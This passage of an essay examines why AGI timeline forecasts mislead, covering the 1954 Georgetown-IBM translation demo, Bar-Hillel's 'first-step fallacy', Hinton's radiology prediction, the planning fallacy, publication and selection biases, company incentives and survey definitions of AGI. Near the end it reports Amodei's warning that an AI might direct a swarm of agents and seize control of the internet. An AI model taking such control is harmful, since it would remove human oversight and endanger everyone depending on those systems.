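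Cuthbert Hurd of IBM also named a date, as Dostert had. In a slide presentation with the same title as his paper, Hutchins quotes Hurd as saying that IBM would design a special translating machine. It would be ready in three to five years, by which time the Georgetown scholars believed they could finish the "literary" side.

The deadline passed between 1957 and 1959. Georgetown received no official support for further research until June 1956, and after examining the 1954 codes for a few months, the new team abandoned that approach and split into four groups with different methods. So even the people who had given the demonstration did not continue with its method.

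In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported to the American agencies that had paid for machine translation research. Its chairman was John Pierce, the Bell Labs director who had asked Minsky in 1961 how long he would have to wait. The committee found no immediate prospect of useful machine translation of scientific text, because people still had to edit the output extensively. Most American funding for the research ended soon afterward.

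The committee also pointed out that the 1954 translations had needed no editing, while those from later Georgetown systems did. Hutchins considers this comparison invalid because the builders had designed the 1954 program for the specific sentences it translated. The same objection applies to Dostert's forecast. Anyone who took the 1954 output as a fair sample of how well a machine could translate Russian would have expected too much at first and then thought the later systems were worse, although they attempted far more.

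### The first-step fallacy

Bar-Hillel came to call this kind of reasoning "the fallacy of the first step", as Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) recounts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of the best-known critics of early AI research, took it up in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, where Dreyfus (1992) quotes a talk that Bar-Hillel gave to AI researchers. The reasoning that Bar-Hillel criticised has two premises and a conclusion:

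1. A computer can now do a little of a task that no computer could do before.
2. The remaining steps are of the same kind as the first and require only technical skill.
3. Therefore, computers will soon do the task well.

Bar-Hillel rejected the second premise. He thought that going from not doing something at all to doing it a little was a much smaller step than going from there to doing it well. Even if the premise is true, the argument doesn't yield a date, because a forecaster also needs to know how many steps remain and how long each will take, and a single demonstration doesn't show either.

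Translation illustrates why the later steps can be harder. Researchers solved many problems quickly in the early 1950s, and some became convinced that a working system was close. Bar-Hillel thought they had solved the simplest problems first. His paper *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960) describes a 20-word Russian sentence with a few tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles 16 of the words and leaves four with three possible translations each, 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 renderings remain, so the program has eliminated more than 99% of the possibilities.

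The job is almost finished by that measure, but the program's methods have already failed on the four unsettled words, and choosing among the 81 renderings at random would give it only a 1 in 81 chance of picking any given one. Bar-Hillel compared this with what other researchers had called the "80% fallacy", the belief that the last 20% of a job will take a quarter of the effort that went into the first 80%. He expected it to take many times that effort, with a few percent remaining out of reach.

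Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel was too generous. He argued that before calling something a first step, a researcher needs a reason to believe that further steps like it could eventually reach the goal. Without that reason, the work may even lead in the opposite direction. His objection therefore also applies to the first premise, because a program that produces a correct sentence by a method that cannot be extended has arguably not begun to translate.

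Dreyfus's best evidence comes from programs for "micro-worlds", small artificial domains that researchers hoped to enlarge and join together. Around 1970 Terry Winograd of MIT wrote SHRDLU, a program that held typed conversations about a set of toy blocks. It could correctly say which blocks it owned, but only because its data labelled them "owned". Simon pointed out that it had no way to test ownership, for instance by recalling how it had acquired a block. In a 1973 grant proposal, Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert reported that several people had tried to extend SHRDLU and had not got very far. They blamed the program's complexity, whereas Dreyfus blamed the idea of a micro-world.

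Another of Dreyfus's examples shows that a method can generalise well within its domain and still be useless outside it. In 1968 Adolfo Guzmán wrote a program that examined line drawings of flat-sided solids and used the shapes of the corners to work out which surfaces belonged to the same object. David Waltz extended the method to drawings with shadows and cracks by adding three more types of corner. But neither version could interpret curved objects, because both relied on places where straight lines meet.

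Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, had already replied to Dreyfus's earlier papers. He accused Dreyfus of taking the failure of one algorithm as evidence that no algorithm could solve the problem. He also objected that Dreyfus treated computer chess as a yes-or-no question, when some computers could already play to some degree, and that he had not considered what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert was right about chess. A program beat Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press, and Deep Blue beat the world champion 30 years later.

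At a symposium in October 1967, Bar-Hillel planned to argue that a computer that plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well may not play the rest well. The day before his talk, Papert told the audience that a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT played as well as a talented player with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel admitted in his talk that he seemed to have been wrong, and later went to MIT to play against the program.

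Forbes reports that the program made every move by the book, taking about a second each time, until Bar-Hillel deliberately chose a tenth move that no expert would have recommended. The program worked on its reply for about a minute and a half and then blundered so badly that he was clearly going to win. His odd move exposed what the program could not do, as unseen text would have done for machine translation in 1954. It did not show how long chess programs would have that weakness.

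### Performance, competence and names

Brooks (2017), a roboticist who once ran MIT's main AI laboratory, explains that demonstrations impress people more than they should because we are used to inferring a person's general competence from a single performance. If someone says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we assume that they know the shape of a Frisbee, roughly how far a person can throw one, and that a three-month-old baby can't play. In 2017, image-labelling systems could produce the same caption but could not answer questions about any of these things. People who heard about the caption still credited the systems with the understanding that a person would need to write it.

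Current AI models can answer Brooks's Frisbee questions, so his example is out of date. But inferring general competence from success at one task is still unreliable. As Hassabis's complaint about "jagged intelligences" illustrates, a mathematics medal is much weaker evidence of general competence in a model than in a person.

The names of programs can encourage the same mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, McDermott (1976) mocked fellow AI researchers for using "wishful mnemonics", or naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND may mislead other people and himself. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead, to see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood something.

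One of his examples was the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Simon developed from 1957. The program compared a problem's current state with the desired one, picked a difference between them, and searched for an operation that would reduce it. This worked on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves discs between pegs. But a person first had to describe the possible states, differences and operations in a form the program could use, and for most everyday problems that is the hard part. McDermott thought it should have been called "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher", which describes the method and would have caused much less excitement.

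Brooks makes a similar point about ordinary verbs. Researchers say that a program "plans", "reads" or "reasons" when it does one narrow part of what people mean by the word, and press offices and headline writers then drop the qualifications. You can't tell from the verb whether a system has the ability. McDermott ended by saying he believed other fields had faults just as bad.

### Reading scans and doing a radiologist's job

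At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on many examples, would do better than radiologists within five years, although he allowed that it might take ten. Such networks had recently become much better at recognising objects in photographs, so it was reasonable to expect progress with medical images.

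Hinton's five years ended in 2021 and his ten end in late 2026, but American hospitals still want more radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in 2025 that radiology training programmes in the United States had offered a record 1,208 places that year, 4% more than in 2024. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, about 48% higher than in 2015. In May 2025, Steve Lohr reported in The New York Times that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than when Hinton spoke, and was using more than 250 AI models.

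One reason is that interpreting images is only part of a radiologist's job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. They also supervise scans, discuss results with other doctors and patients, and teach. If software did all the interpretation and nobody had to check it, each radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as many cases (1 ÷ 0.64). A hospital would then need 36% fewer radiologists for the same number of scans, but if the number of scans rose by 56%, it would need as many as before.

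Another reason is that a model may do worse in a new hospital. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues published a study of neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on images from outside hospitals than on new images from the hospitals that supplied the training data. Good results on new images from the same hospitals therefore did not show that a network would work elsewhere.

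Hinton's claim looks much better if restricted to reading images. In 2025, Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported results from a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of more than 100,000 women. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the control group. In the AI-supported group, AI estimated the risk and sent most mammograms to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Radiologists detected 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group, with 44% fewer readings. But a radiologist still examined every mammogram, so the trial tested how well radiologists worked with AI, not whether AI could replace them.

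Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of his view of the technology, but his advice was about whether to train doctors, which depends on the whole job.

### What a list of missing pieces leaves out

A more careful forecaster lists what current systems still lack and estimates how long each gap will take to close, rather than relying on one demonstration. Hassabis uses this approach, called the inside view. His list of missing abilities includes consistency, continual learning, memory and long-term planning. Hindustan Times' *Artificial general intelligence may be just 5 to 7 years away* reports him saying in New Delhi in February 2026 that current systems can plan over short periods but, unlike people, can't plan coherently over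 years.

A list like this can make a goal seem closer than it is, even if every estimate on it is reasonable. If each of the four abilities independently has an 80% chance of arriving within five years, the chance of getting all four is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41%. If AGI also requires two abilities that nobody has thought to list, with the same odds, the chance falls to about 26%. Researchers may not discover that those two are missing until the first four are in place.

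The calculation can also be too pessimistic. A single advance might provide both memory and continual learning, in which case the probabilities are not independent and the overall chance is higher. An item on the list may also prove unnecessary. The objection to the inside view is therefore that a list of known gaps leaves out unknown factors, which can shorten the timeline as well as lengthen it.

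Experiments on ordinary projects suggest that the omissions usually do cause delay. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to expect a project to go according to plan even when they know that similar projects have run late. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). They asked 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses to predict when they would submit them. On average, the students expected to take 33.9 days but took 55.5. Fewer than a third finished by the date they had predicted.

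The students had also estimated how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Their average answer was 48.6 days, about a week less than the actual average. A worst-case estimate like this may include only the problems that come to mind, and so have the same defect as the list of missing abilities.

In another of their experiments, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. Most of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, while only 7% concerned their past experience and 3% concerned problems that might arise. The researchers then asked some students to recall when they had finished earlier assignments and to connect that experience with the new one. About 60% of these students finished by their predicted date, compared with about 29% of those who received no such instruction. Students who recalled their past experience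 without having to apply it did only slightly better than those who received no instruction.

In a 1995 study, the same researchers asked students for the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing a project. The students were overconfident at every level, with 13% finishing by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date.

These results don't justify multiplying a five-year AGI claim by 1.64. Students writing a thesis know that thousands of others have finished one, and their deadline limits the delay, whereas researchers trying to build AGI have no such precedent or deadline. But people estimate thesis and AGI dates in the same way, by imagining the remaining work and giving little weight to how earlier estimates turned out. The 1994 experiments also found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take but not how long other people's would,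 which is a reason to compare a builder's date with one from an informed outsider.

### First steps that led further

Even in 1954, not everyone treated the Georgetown-IBM demonstration as a nearly finished translator. Writing in *Computers and Automation*, Neil Macdonald emphasised that a vast amount of work remained. He called its 250 words and six syntactic structures "simply a 'Kitty Hawk' flight", referring to the beach in North Carolina where the Wright brothers made the first powered aeroplane flights in 1903. He meant the comparison as a caution, but it also suggests an objection to Bar-Hillel, because Kitty Hawk was the first step towards modern aviation.

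The Wrights spent the two years after their first flights improving the same basic design. Their first flight lasted 12 seconds and their longest that day 59 seconds. In October 1905, Wilbur Wright flew for 39 minutes. By then an observer had a series of measurements from one line of work and good reason to think the method could be extended. The Georgetown researchers gave up the 1954 approach before they had anything comparable.

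Dostert correctly predicted that computers would translate, but his demonstration contained little of the method that eventually made it possible. From 1977 a Canadian system called METEO translated weather bulletins from English into French, a narrow field with a small vocabulary. If weather counts as one of Dostert's "important functional areas", translation in that area arrived about 20 years later than he forecast. In the late 1980s researchers at IBM began to estimate translations statistically from the English and French records of the Canadian parliament, and in 2016 Google moved its translation service to neural networks. The IBM and Google systems learned from huge collections of translated text and did not rely on codes that a linguist had attached to each word.

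The demonstration did help the field by attracting research money. Hutchins thinks this was probably a more important aim for Dostert than the translations.

The later success also refuted Bar-Hillel's best-known argument. He asked how a machine could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy named John looking for his toy box. A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen here because a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could let a computer work this out. When colleagues suggested giving the machine the necessary knowledge, he answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People also know indefinitely many facts by inference. For example, someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine, ten or eleven.

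Current language models choose the right meaning of "pen" and translate the sentence correctly. They learned enough from text to do this, without anyone writing an encyclopedia for them or listing the relative sizes of boxes and pens. This result is weak evidence of general ability, because researchers have discussed the sentence for more than 60 years and the models were probably trained on those discussions. New sentences that depend on the sizes of other objects are a better test, just as unseen Russian sentences would have been in 1954. Still, this one success is enough to refute Bar-Hillel's claim that no imaginable program could translate the sentence correctly.

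He considered the ways he knew of giving a machine knowledge about the world, found that none would work, and concluded that the problem was insoluble for the foreseeable future and probably for good. He failed to allow for methods that nobody had yet discovered, just as the optimists fail to allow for undiscovered obstacles. His practical advice, that machines should produce a draft for a human editor to correct, has lasted better, and many translation companies now work this way.

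A trend over many steps is better evidence than one demonstration, because it shows how fast progress is and whether the method still works on harder cases. The growing length of the tasks that AI agents can complete is one such trend. But a trend can stop. Brooks used to show research sponsors the storage capacity of an iPod costing about $400, which doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. The best iPod that year had 128 gigabytes, because once the device could hold a person's whole music collection, customers had little reason to pay for more.

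A trend must also measure the right thing. Bar-Hillel's imaginary program would have scored very well on the number of renderings eliminated, even though it could not choose the last four words. It would have scored much worse on the share of sentences it translated correctly from texts its builders had not seen.

A forecaster commits the first-step fallacy by offering a demonstration as the reason for a date without evidence that the remaining steps resemble the first. Such evidence could include a record of the same method succeeding on harder and unfamiliar cases. Pointing out the fallacy doesn't show that the goal is impossible or even distant, since a badly supported prediction may still come true.

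A history of failed predictions is not enough to show that new ones will fail. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a pessimistic report on AI research. A letter writer in The New York Review of Books objected that he had mostly just inferred from past disappointments that further optimism was unjustified. The writer argued that without a better account of why the earlier programs had failed, Lighthill could not rule out that new programs would soon overcome the difficulty.

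Bar-Hillel's own forecasts show the limits of the objection. Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that fully automatic, highly accurate translation seemed out of the question in the near future, and he was right. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and considered it "quite certain" that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of qualified human translators' work, even for scientific texts. The weakness of the early demonstrations was a good reason to doubt that success was near, but it could not support a claim about every future method.

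## Who makes predictions, and which ones are heard

Predictions of AGI within five years would keep appearing even if every forecaster reasoned well. Experts disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, so at any time some expect it soon, and they have more reason to speak up than their colleagues do.

### A thousand honest guesses

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 AI researchers, each has a best guess of the number of years until AGI. The guesses follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve. If the median guess is 20 years and the natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1, about two-thirds of the researchers guess between 7 and 54 years.

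Five years is a quarter of the 20-year median, and the natural logarithm of a quarter is −1.39. If the logarithms of the forecasts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, 8.3% of them are more than 1.39 below the middle. So about 83 of the 1,000 researchers expect AGI within five years, including about 11 who expect it within two, even though nobody has exaggerated. Another 83 or so expect to wait more than 80 years.

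If a new group with the same spread of opinion is asked ten years later, about 83 of its members will again expect AGI within five years. A journalist who wants a five-year claim can therefore find one in any decade. A historian who later collects these claims will have a long list of failed predictions, even though the typical researcher never predicted AGI within five years.

The number of such claims still provides some information. With the same spread, about 19 researchers would expect AGI within five years if the median were 40 years, compared with about 244 if it were 10 years. One researcher's claim is very weak evidence of what the field thinks, but a large rise in the share of researchers who agree with it would suggest that opinion had moved. A survey measuring that share has to include researchers who would not have volunteered a date.

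### Why near dates get published

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives five reasons to expect published forecasts to be earlier than the forecasts people actually hold. One is that people tend to state a belief when they think others don't share it. For example, "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", which probably doesn't reflect what most people believe. Similarly, an author with an ordinary view of when AGI will arrive has little to write a book about. But this bias favours very late dates as well as very early ones, so it may widen the range of published forecasts more than it shifts their midpoint.

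Concern about AI makes only the early predictions more widely heard. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to worry about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and so talks about it more. Publishers probably also prefer more alarming books.

People who compile predictions can add bias by leaving some out. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The collection that Armstrong and Sotala analysed counted Kurzweil's position as a prediction but left out Kapor's. It also included answers from a group whose members had apparently said whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The compilers recorded only the "within 70 years" answers, so the horizon in the data came mainly from the wording of the question.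 AI Impacts tried to correct these errors in its own version of the collection.

Better record-keeping can't recover predictions that people had no reason to make. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others won't, because they don't think it will exist in the year they are describing. A reader of all ten books would find five predictions, all for dates before 2050.

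The fifth bias is that optimists are more likely to become AI experts. It also affects surveys of experts. The other four should be much weaker in surveys, because people usually answer anonymously and with little effort, and they decide to take part before they see the question. AI Impacts therefore compared surveys with public statements to estimate the effect of those four. At a very rough estimate, the median date in public statements was less than a decade earlier than in surveys.

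When researchers who expect AGI soon are more likely to publicize their forecasts, the share of early dates the public hears can rise sharply while the median shifts only modestly. In the illustrative group, suppose 30% of the researchers who expect AGI within five years say so in public, while only 6% of the others announce their dates. The public then hears from about 25 of the 83 optimists and 55 of the other 917 researchers. Five-year claims make up 31% of the public forecasts, almost four times their share in the whole group, but the median falls only from 20 years to 13.

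### How optimists become the experts

A student who thinks that machines could match people within her lifetime has a stronger reason to study AI than one who thinks it will take three centuries. Among those who choose AI, the most optimistic are also the most likely to work on AGI. Journalists who want an expert opinion therefore often call people who chose the field partly because they were optimistic about it.

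AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found that, as expected, the median AGI researcher's forecast was about two decades earlier than that of the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers were in turn more optimistic than people outside the field, though those samples were small. Of the 41 statements since 2000 in the collection, 13 came from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else. Surveys don't remove this selection bias, because 80% of those AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at AI or AGI researchers.

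The illustrative group shows how specialists' forecasts can differ from other researchers' without anyone changing their mind. About 244 of the 1,000 researchers expect AGI within ten years. Suppose that 30% of them specialise in AGI, compared with 10% of the others. The group then has about 149 specialists, whose median forecast is roughly ten years, and 851 other researchers, whose median is about 21. The specialists' median is further from that of the whole group, which is why AI Impacts attributes most of the bias to them.

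AGI researchers may also give earlier dates because they know more. AI Impacts says it can't rule this out, and it treats the two-decade gap as a probable upper limit on the selection bias between the two groups. A better study would ask students for their forecasts before they choose a specialty and again several years later. If the future AGI researchers were already more optimistic as students, selection would explain the gap. If their forecasts changed only after they joined the field, the cause would be either what they learned or their new colleagues' influence.

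### What speakers can gain

In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, appeared with President Trump to announce Stargate, a large investment in AI infrastructure. Son said that AGI was "coming very, very soon". Hanna and Bender (2025) open *The Myth of AGI* with his remark. They argue that companies define AGI in whatever way suits their business, and that promising it helps executives raise private and public money while avoiding accountability. Son's remark fits their argument well, since he gave no date or test for AGI and had an investment to justify.

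Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the online course provider Coursera, described several motives for claiming that AI could wipe out humanity at a summit in New Delhi in October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he said such claims bring publicity and convince investors that a company's technology must be powerful. He also said companies use fear to persuade regulators to block cheaper, freely available models. Most of his reasoning also applies to claims that AGI is near. Sarma and colleagues add that optimistic forecasts attract talented people as well as money.

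Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts its expected value at more than $1 trillion. At that price, investors are mostly paying for future profits, so a change in their beliefs about AGI can move the share price even if current sales stay the same. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* reports a common suspicion that OpenAI and Anthropic were advertising their models when they disclosed alarming security incidents before their planned share listings. But the companies would also have had to disclose real incidents, so the timing alone doesn't show that advertising was the motive.

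Some speakers want to change policy. In May 2026 Hassabis ended a presentation of Google's new products by saying that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". The singularity usually means the point at which technological change outruns human understanding, but Hassabis said he used the word for the present era. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he used "a little bit provocative" terms partly because he wanted more urgency.

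Hassabis told Semafor that he and his colleagues had debated the ending and that he wanted to be authentic about his views on AGI. He also admitted choosing the words for their effect, which is compatible with believing them. In the Axios interview he still expected AGI around 2030, with 2029 as a possibility.

Journalists and social media determine which forecasts most people hear. Tom's Guide reported in October 2026 that Hassabis expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, but its headline mentioned only 2028. On 31 August that year, Elon Musk posted a prediction that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The post had 1.54 million views when Marcus (2026) reproduced it two days later in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. Marcus compared it with Musk's April 2024 prediction that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025, and accused him of quietly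 moving the date by two years. The two predictions describe somewhat different capabilities, but most people who saw the new post probably didn't have the old one in front of them.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* criticises coverage of extinction warnings for assuming that the people who build the technology know best. According to the article, journalists either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Part of the problem is that building AI and forecasting its progress are different skills, and an interviewer can't check either of them in five minutes.

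### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of AGI can also affect when AGI arrives. If investors believe it is close, they give companies more money for computers and researchers, and the next systems may arrive sooner. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip makers came to treat it as a schedule, because each expected to fall behind if it did not keep up, and their American trade association used the trend as a baseline for planning in the 1990s.

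The comparison is limited because chip makers had a measurable target and years of experience in reaching it, while AGI researchers may still need ideas that funding can't reliably produce. The 1954 translation demonstration helped attract funding for the field, but useful machine translation did not arrive within the three to five years Dostert had forecast.

Expectations can also delay progress. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, has said that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He thought that large language models would not lead to AGI and were taking money from other approaches. His figure is a guess, because nobody can observe what the other approaches would have achieved with that money. His claim about language models now looks weaker, because ARC Prize's own results for July 2026 include a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus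 5 on the first version of his test.

Hassabis's warnings may slow releases if they persuade governments to require more testing. But they may also lead some investors to buy into AI companies before it is too late. Forecasts that are pessimistic about progress may discourage investment, or lead governments to put off preparations they will need later.

Forecasters influence one another. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI laboratories and forecasting groups share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to the same errors. Ten people who name similar dates after reading the same analysis provide much less evidence than ten who worked separately.

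### What incentives do not explain

A drug company profits by saying that its drug works, and some drugs do work. An incentive makes a statement less informative, because the speaker might have made it even if it were untrue, but it doesn't make the statement false. How much weight to give a particular speaker depends on what else is known.

Insiders also have information that the public lacks, such as how an unreleased model performs and whether the latest training methods are still producing gains. This is a good reason to take a laboratory head's forecast for next year seriously. This information helps less with a five-year forecast, because the models that will matter then don't exist yet, even inside the laboratory.

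Sceptics have interests too. Marcus writes a newsletter about the failings of AI, and Hanna and Bender published a book attacking AI hype in 2025. Ng's companies sell courses to people who want to use AI, and some customers might not enrol if they thought AI would soon kill them or make their new skills worthless. University researchers may prefer distant dates because a failed prediction can damage their field's reputation and endanger its funding. It isn't obvious that these pressures together favour early dates, although the companies developing AI have far more money at stake.

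Fundraising alone does not easily explain the events of 2026. NDTV Profit reports that Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic called for a slowdown in AI development, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged extreme caution. A company that only wanted investors' money would have little reason to ask for limits on the work it is raising money for.

Ng's point about regulation is part of the answer, because a rule that slowed everyone could protect the leading companies from cheaper rivals. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share prospectus, concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. That position would equally suit a company seeking protection from competitors and one that sincerely feared the technology but thought that slowing down alone would give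 the lead to someone less careful. Slowing down alone at a financial loss would be much better evidence of sincerity than asking the whole industry to slow down.

### Telling belief from salesmanship

One way to test a speaker's sincerity is to compare what they tell different audiences. Anthropic's prospectus is useful for this because it addresses investors, and the law requires it to describe the risks they face. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's. The filing mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

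The length is weak evidence of what the company believes, since lawyers list risks partly to protect a company from lawsuits. The content is more informative. Zvi thinks it plays down the danger, because he finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If he is right, that counts against the theory that Anthropic talks about danger to impress investors, because it said less about danger in the document written for them. It could also mean that the company softened its real opinion to sell shares. Amodei's public warning in September, which Boston 25 News also reports, was much more specific. He thought an AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the internet in six to twelve months.

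Bets are another test. A person who really gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by a certain date should be glad to risk $8 to win $1. Marcus says that he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and that Musk did not respond. Musk's silence doesn't show much, because a million dollars is a trivial sum to him and the publicity would mostly benefit Marcus. Someone who expects AGI to transform the economy may also doubt that the winnings will be worth having. To avoid that problem, the sceptic can pay at once, and the believer can promise to repay more if the date passes without AGI.

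A company's spending is harder to fake than its forecasts. According to Sarma and colleagues, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. By comparison, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade. But the companies that spend the most also tend to make the boldest claims, so their spending and their forecasts are not independent evidence. A company may also spend heavily because it fears a rival will build AGI first, even if it thinks AGI is probably far away.

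Anthropic's contracts show how hard it is to infer a date from spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is available. The deal looks like a bet on something extraordinary, because six months of payments at that rate would total about $18.6 billion, more than Anthropic's revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

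But revenue was growing so fast that the comparison was soon out of date. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, a rate of about $67 billion a year. The Wall Street Journal, as Zvi quotes it, says the company has agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over seven to ten years and can't cancel most of it. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, so sales at the third-quarter rate would cover the bill before other costs. Zvi puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, which would require further growth. The contracts are good evidence that Anthropic expects customers to keep buying, but they would make sense for a successful software company whether or not AGI arrived by 2030.

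Private forecasts would be more direct evidence, especially if the forecaster wrote them down before having anything to sell. Legg's 2011 forecast comes close, since he made it after co-founding DeepMind but before Google bought the company. His date has hardly moved since then, although far more money is now at stake. Salesmanship doesn't easily explain that stability, but his target may have become less demanding.

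People who leave the laboratories can also describe what their colleagues say in private. When Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation caused such a stir, since others had given similar warnings for years. His rank matters less to the question of whether the builders mean what they say, because he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and gave up a job to say it. But he was only one witness, and his colleagues could all be sincere and still be wrong about the date.

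## How an undefined target sets the date

Two people can agree about how fast AI is improving and still name dates decades apart if they mean different things by AGI. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a 2018 survey that asked people at three AI conferences what share of all paid human tasks AI could feasibly automate at the time, in five years and in ten. The median answers were 21.5%, 40% and 60%. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years, and the same chance that it could automate 99% within 50.

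A reader who accepts all of these figures and defines AGI as AI that can do more than half of paid tasks should expect it in 2025 or 2026, seven or eight years after the survey. If she sets the threshold at 90%, she should expect it in 2043, and at 99%, in 2068. Her beliefs about progress are the same in all three cases. OpenAI's charter sets its threshold at "most" economically valuable work, which is compatible with any of these dates.

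### Every task or every job

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about such dates since 2016. For its largest round, in October 2023, it contacted people who had recently published in six leading journals and conferences, and 2,778 of them (15%) responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, so the survey probably did not attract mainly enthusiasts for the subject.

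Some respondents forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast the full automation of labour, which arrives when people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

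The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116. The 69-year gap is strange because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, or come close to it.

Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, and the questions differed in other ways too. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first forecast when four specific jobs, including surgeon, would be automated, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just pictured one of the hardest jobs to automate may give later dates than people thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

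The respondents may also not have taken "every task" literally. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this a very high bar because it covers physical as well as intellectual work. A system that outperformed people at all office work but couldn't wire a house would not qualify.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each set of three, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average probability reached 50%. That year, 2047, is therefore not the median researcher's answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, shows that the averaging can hide disagreement. Respondents' probabilities for full automation by 2080 or 2100 form two large clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%, so an average between them describes few people's opinion.

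Averaging also raises the short-term forecasts. Adamczewski finds that for early years the average is higher than the median, because a minority of respondents gave high probabilities. The 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 that Grace and colleagues report is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the field as a whole supports five-year claims.

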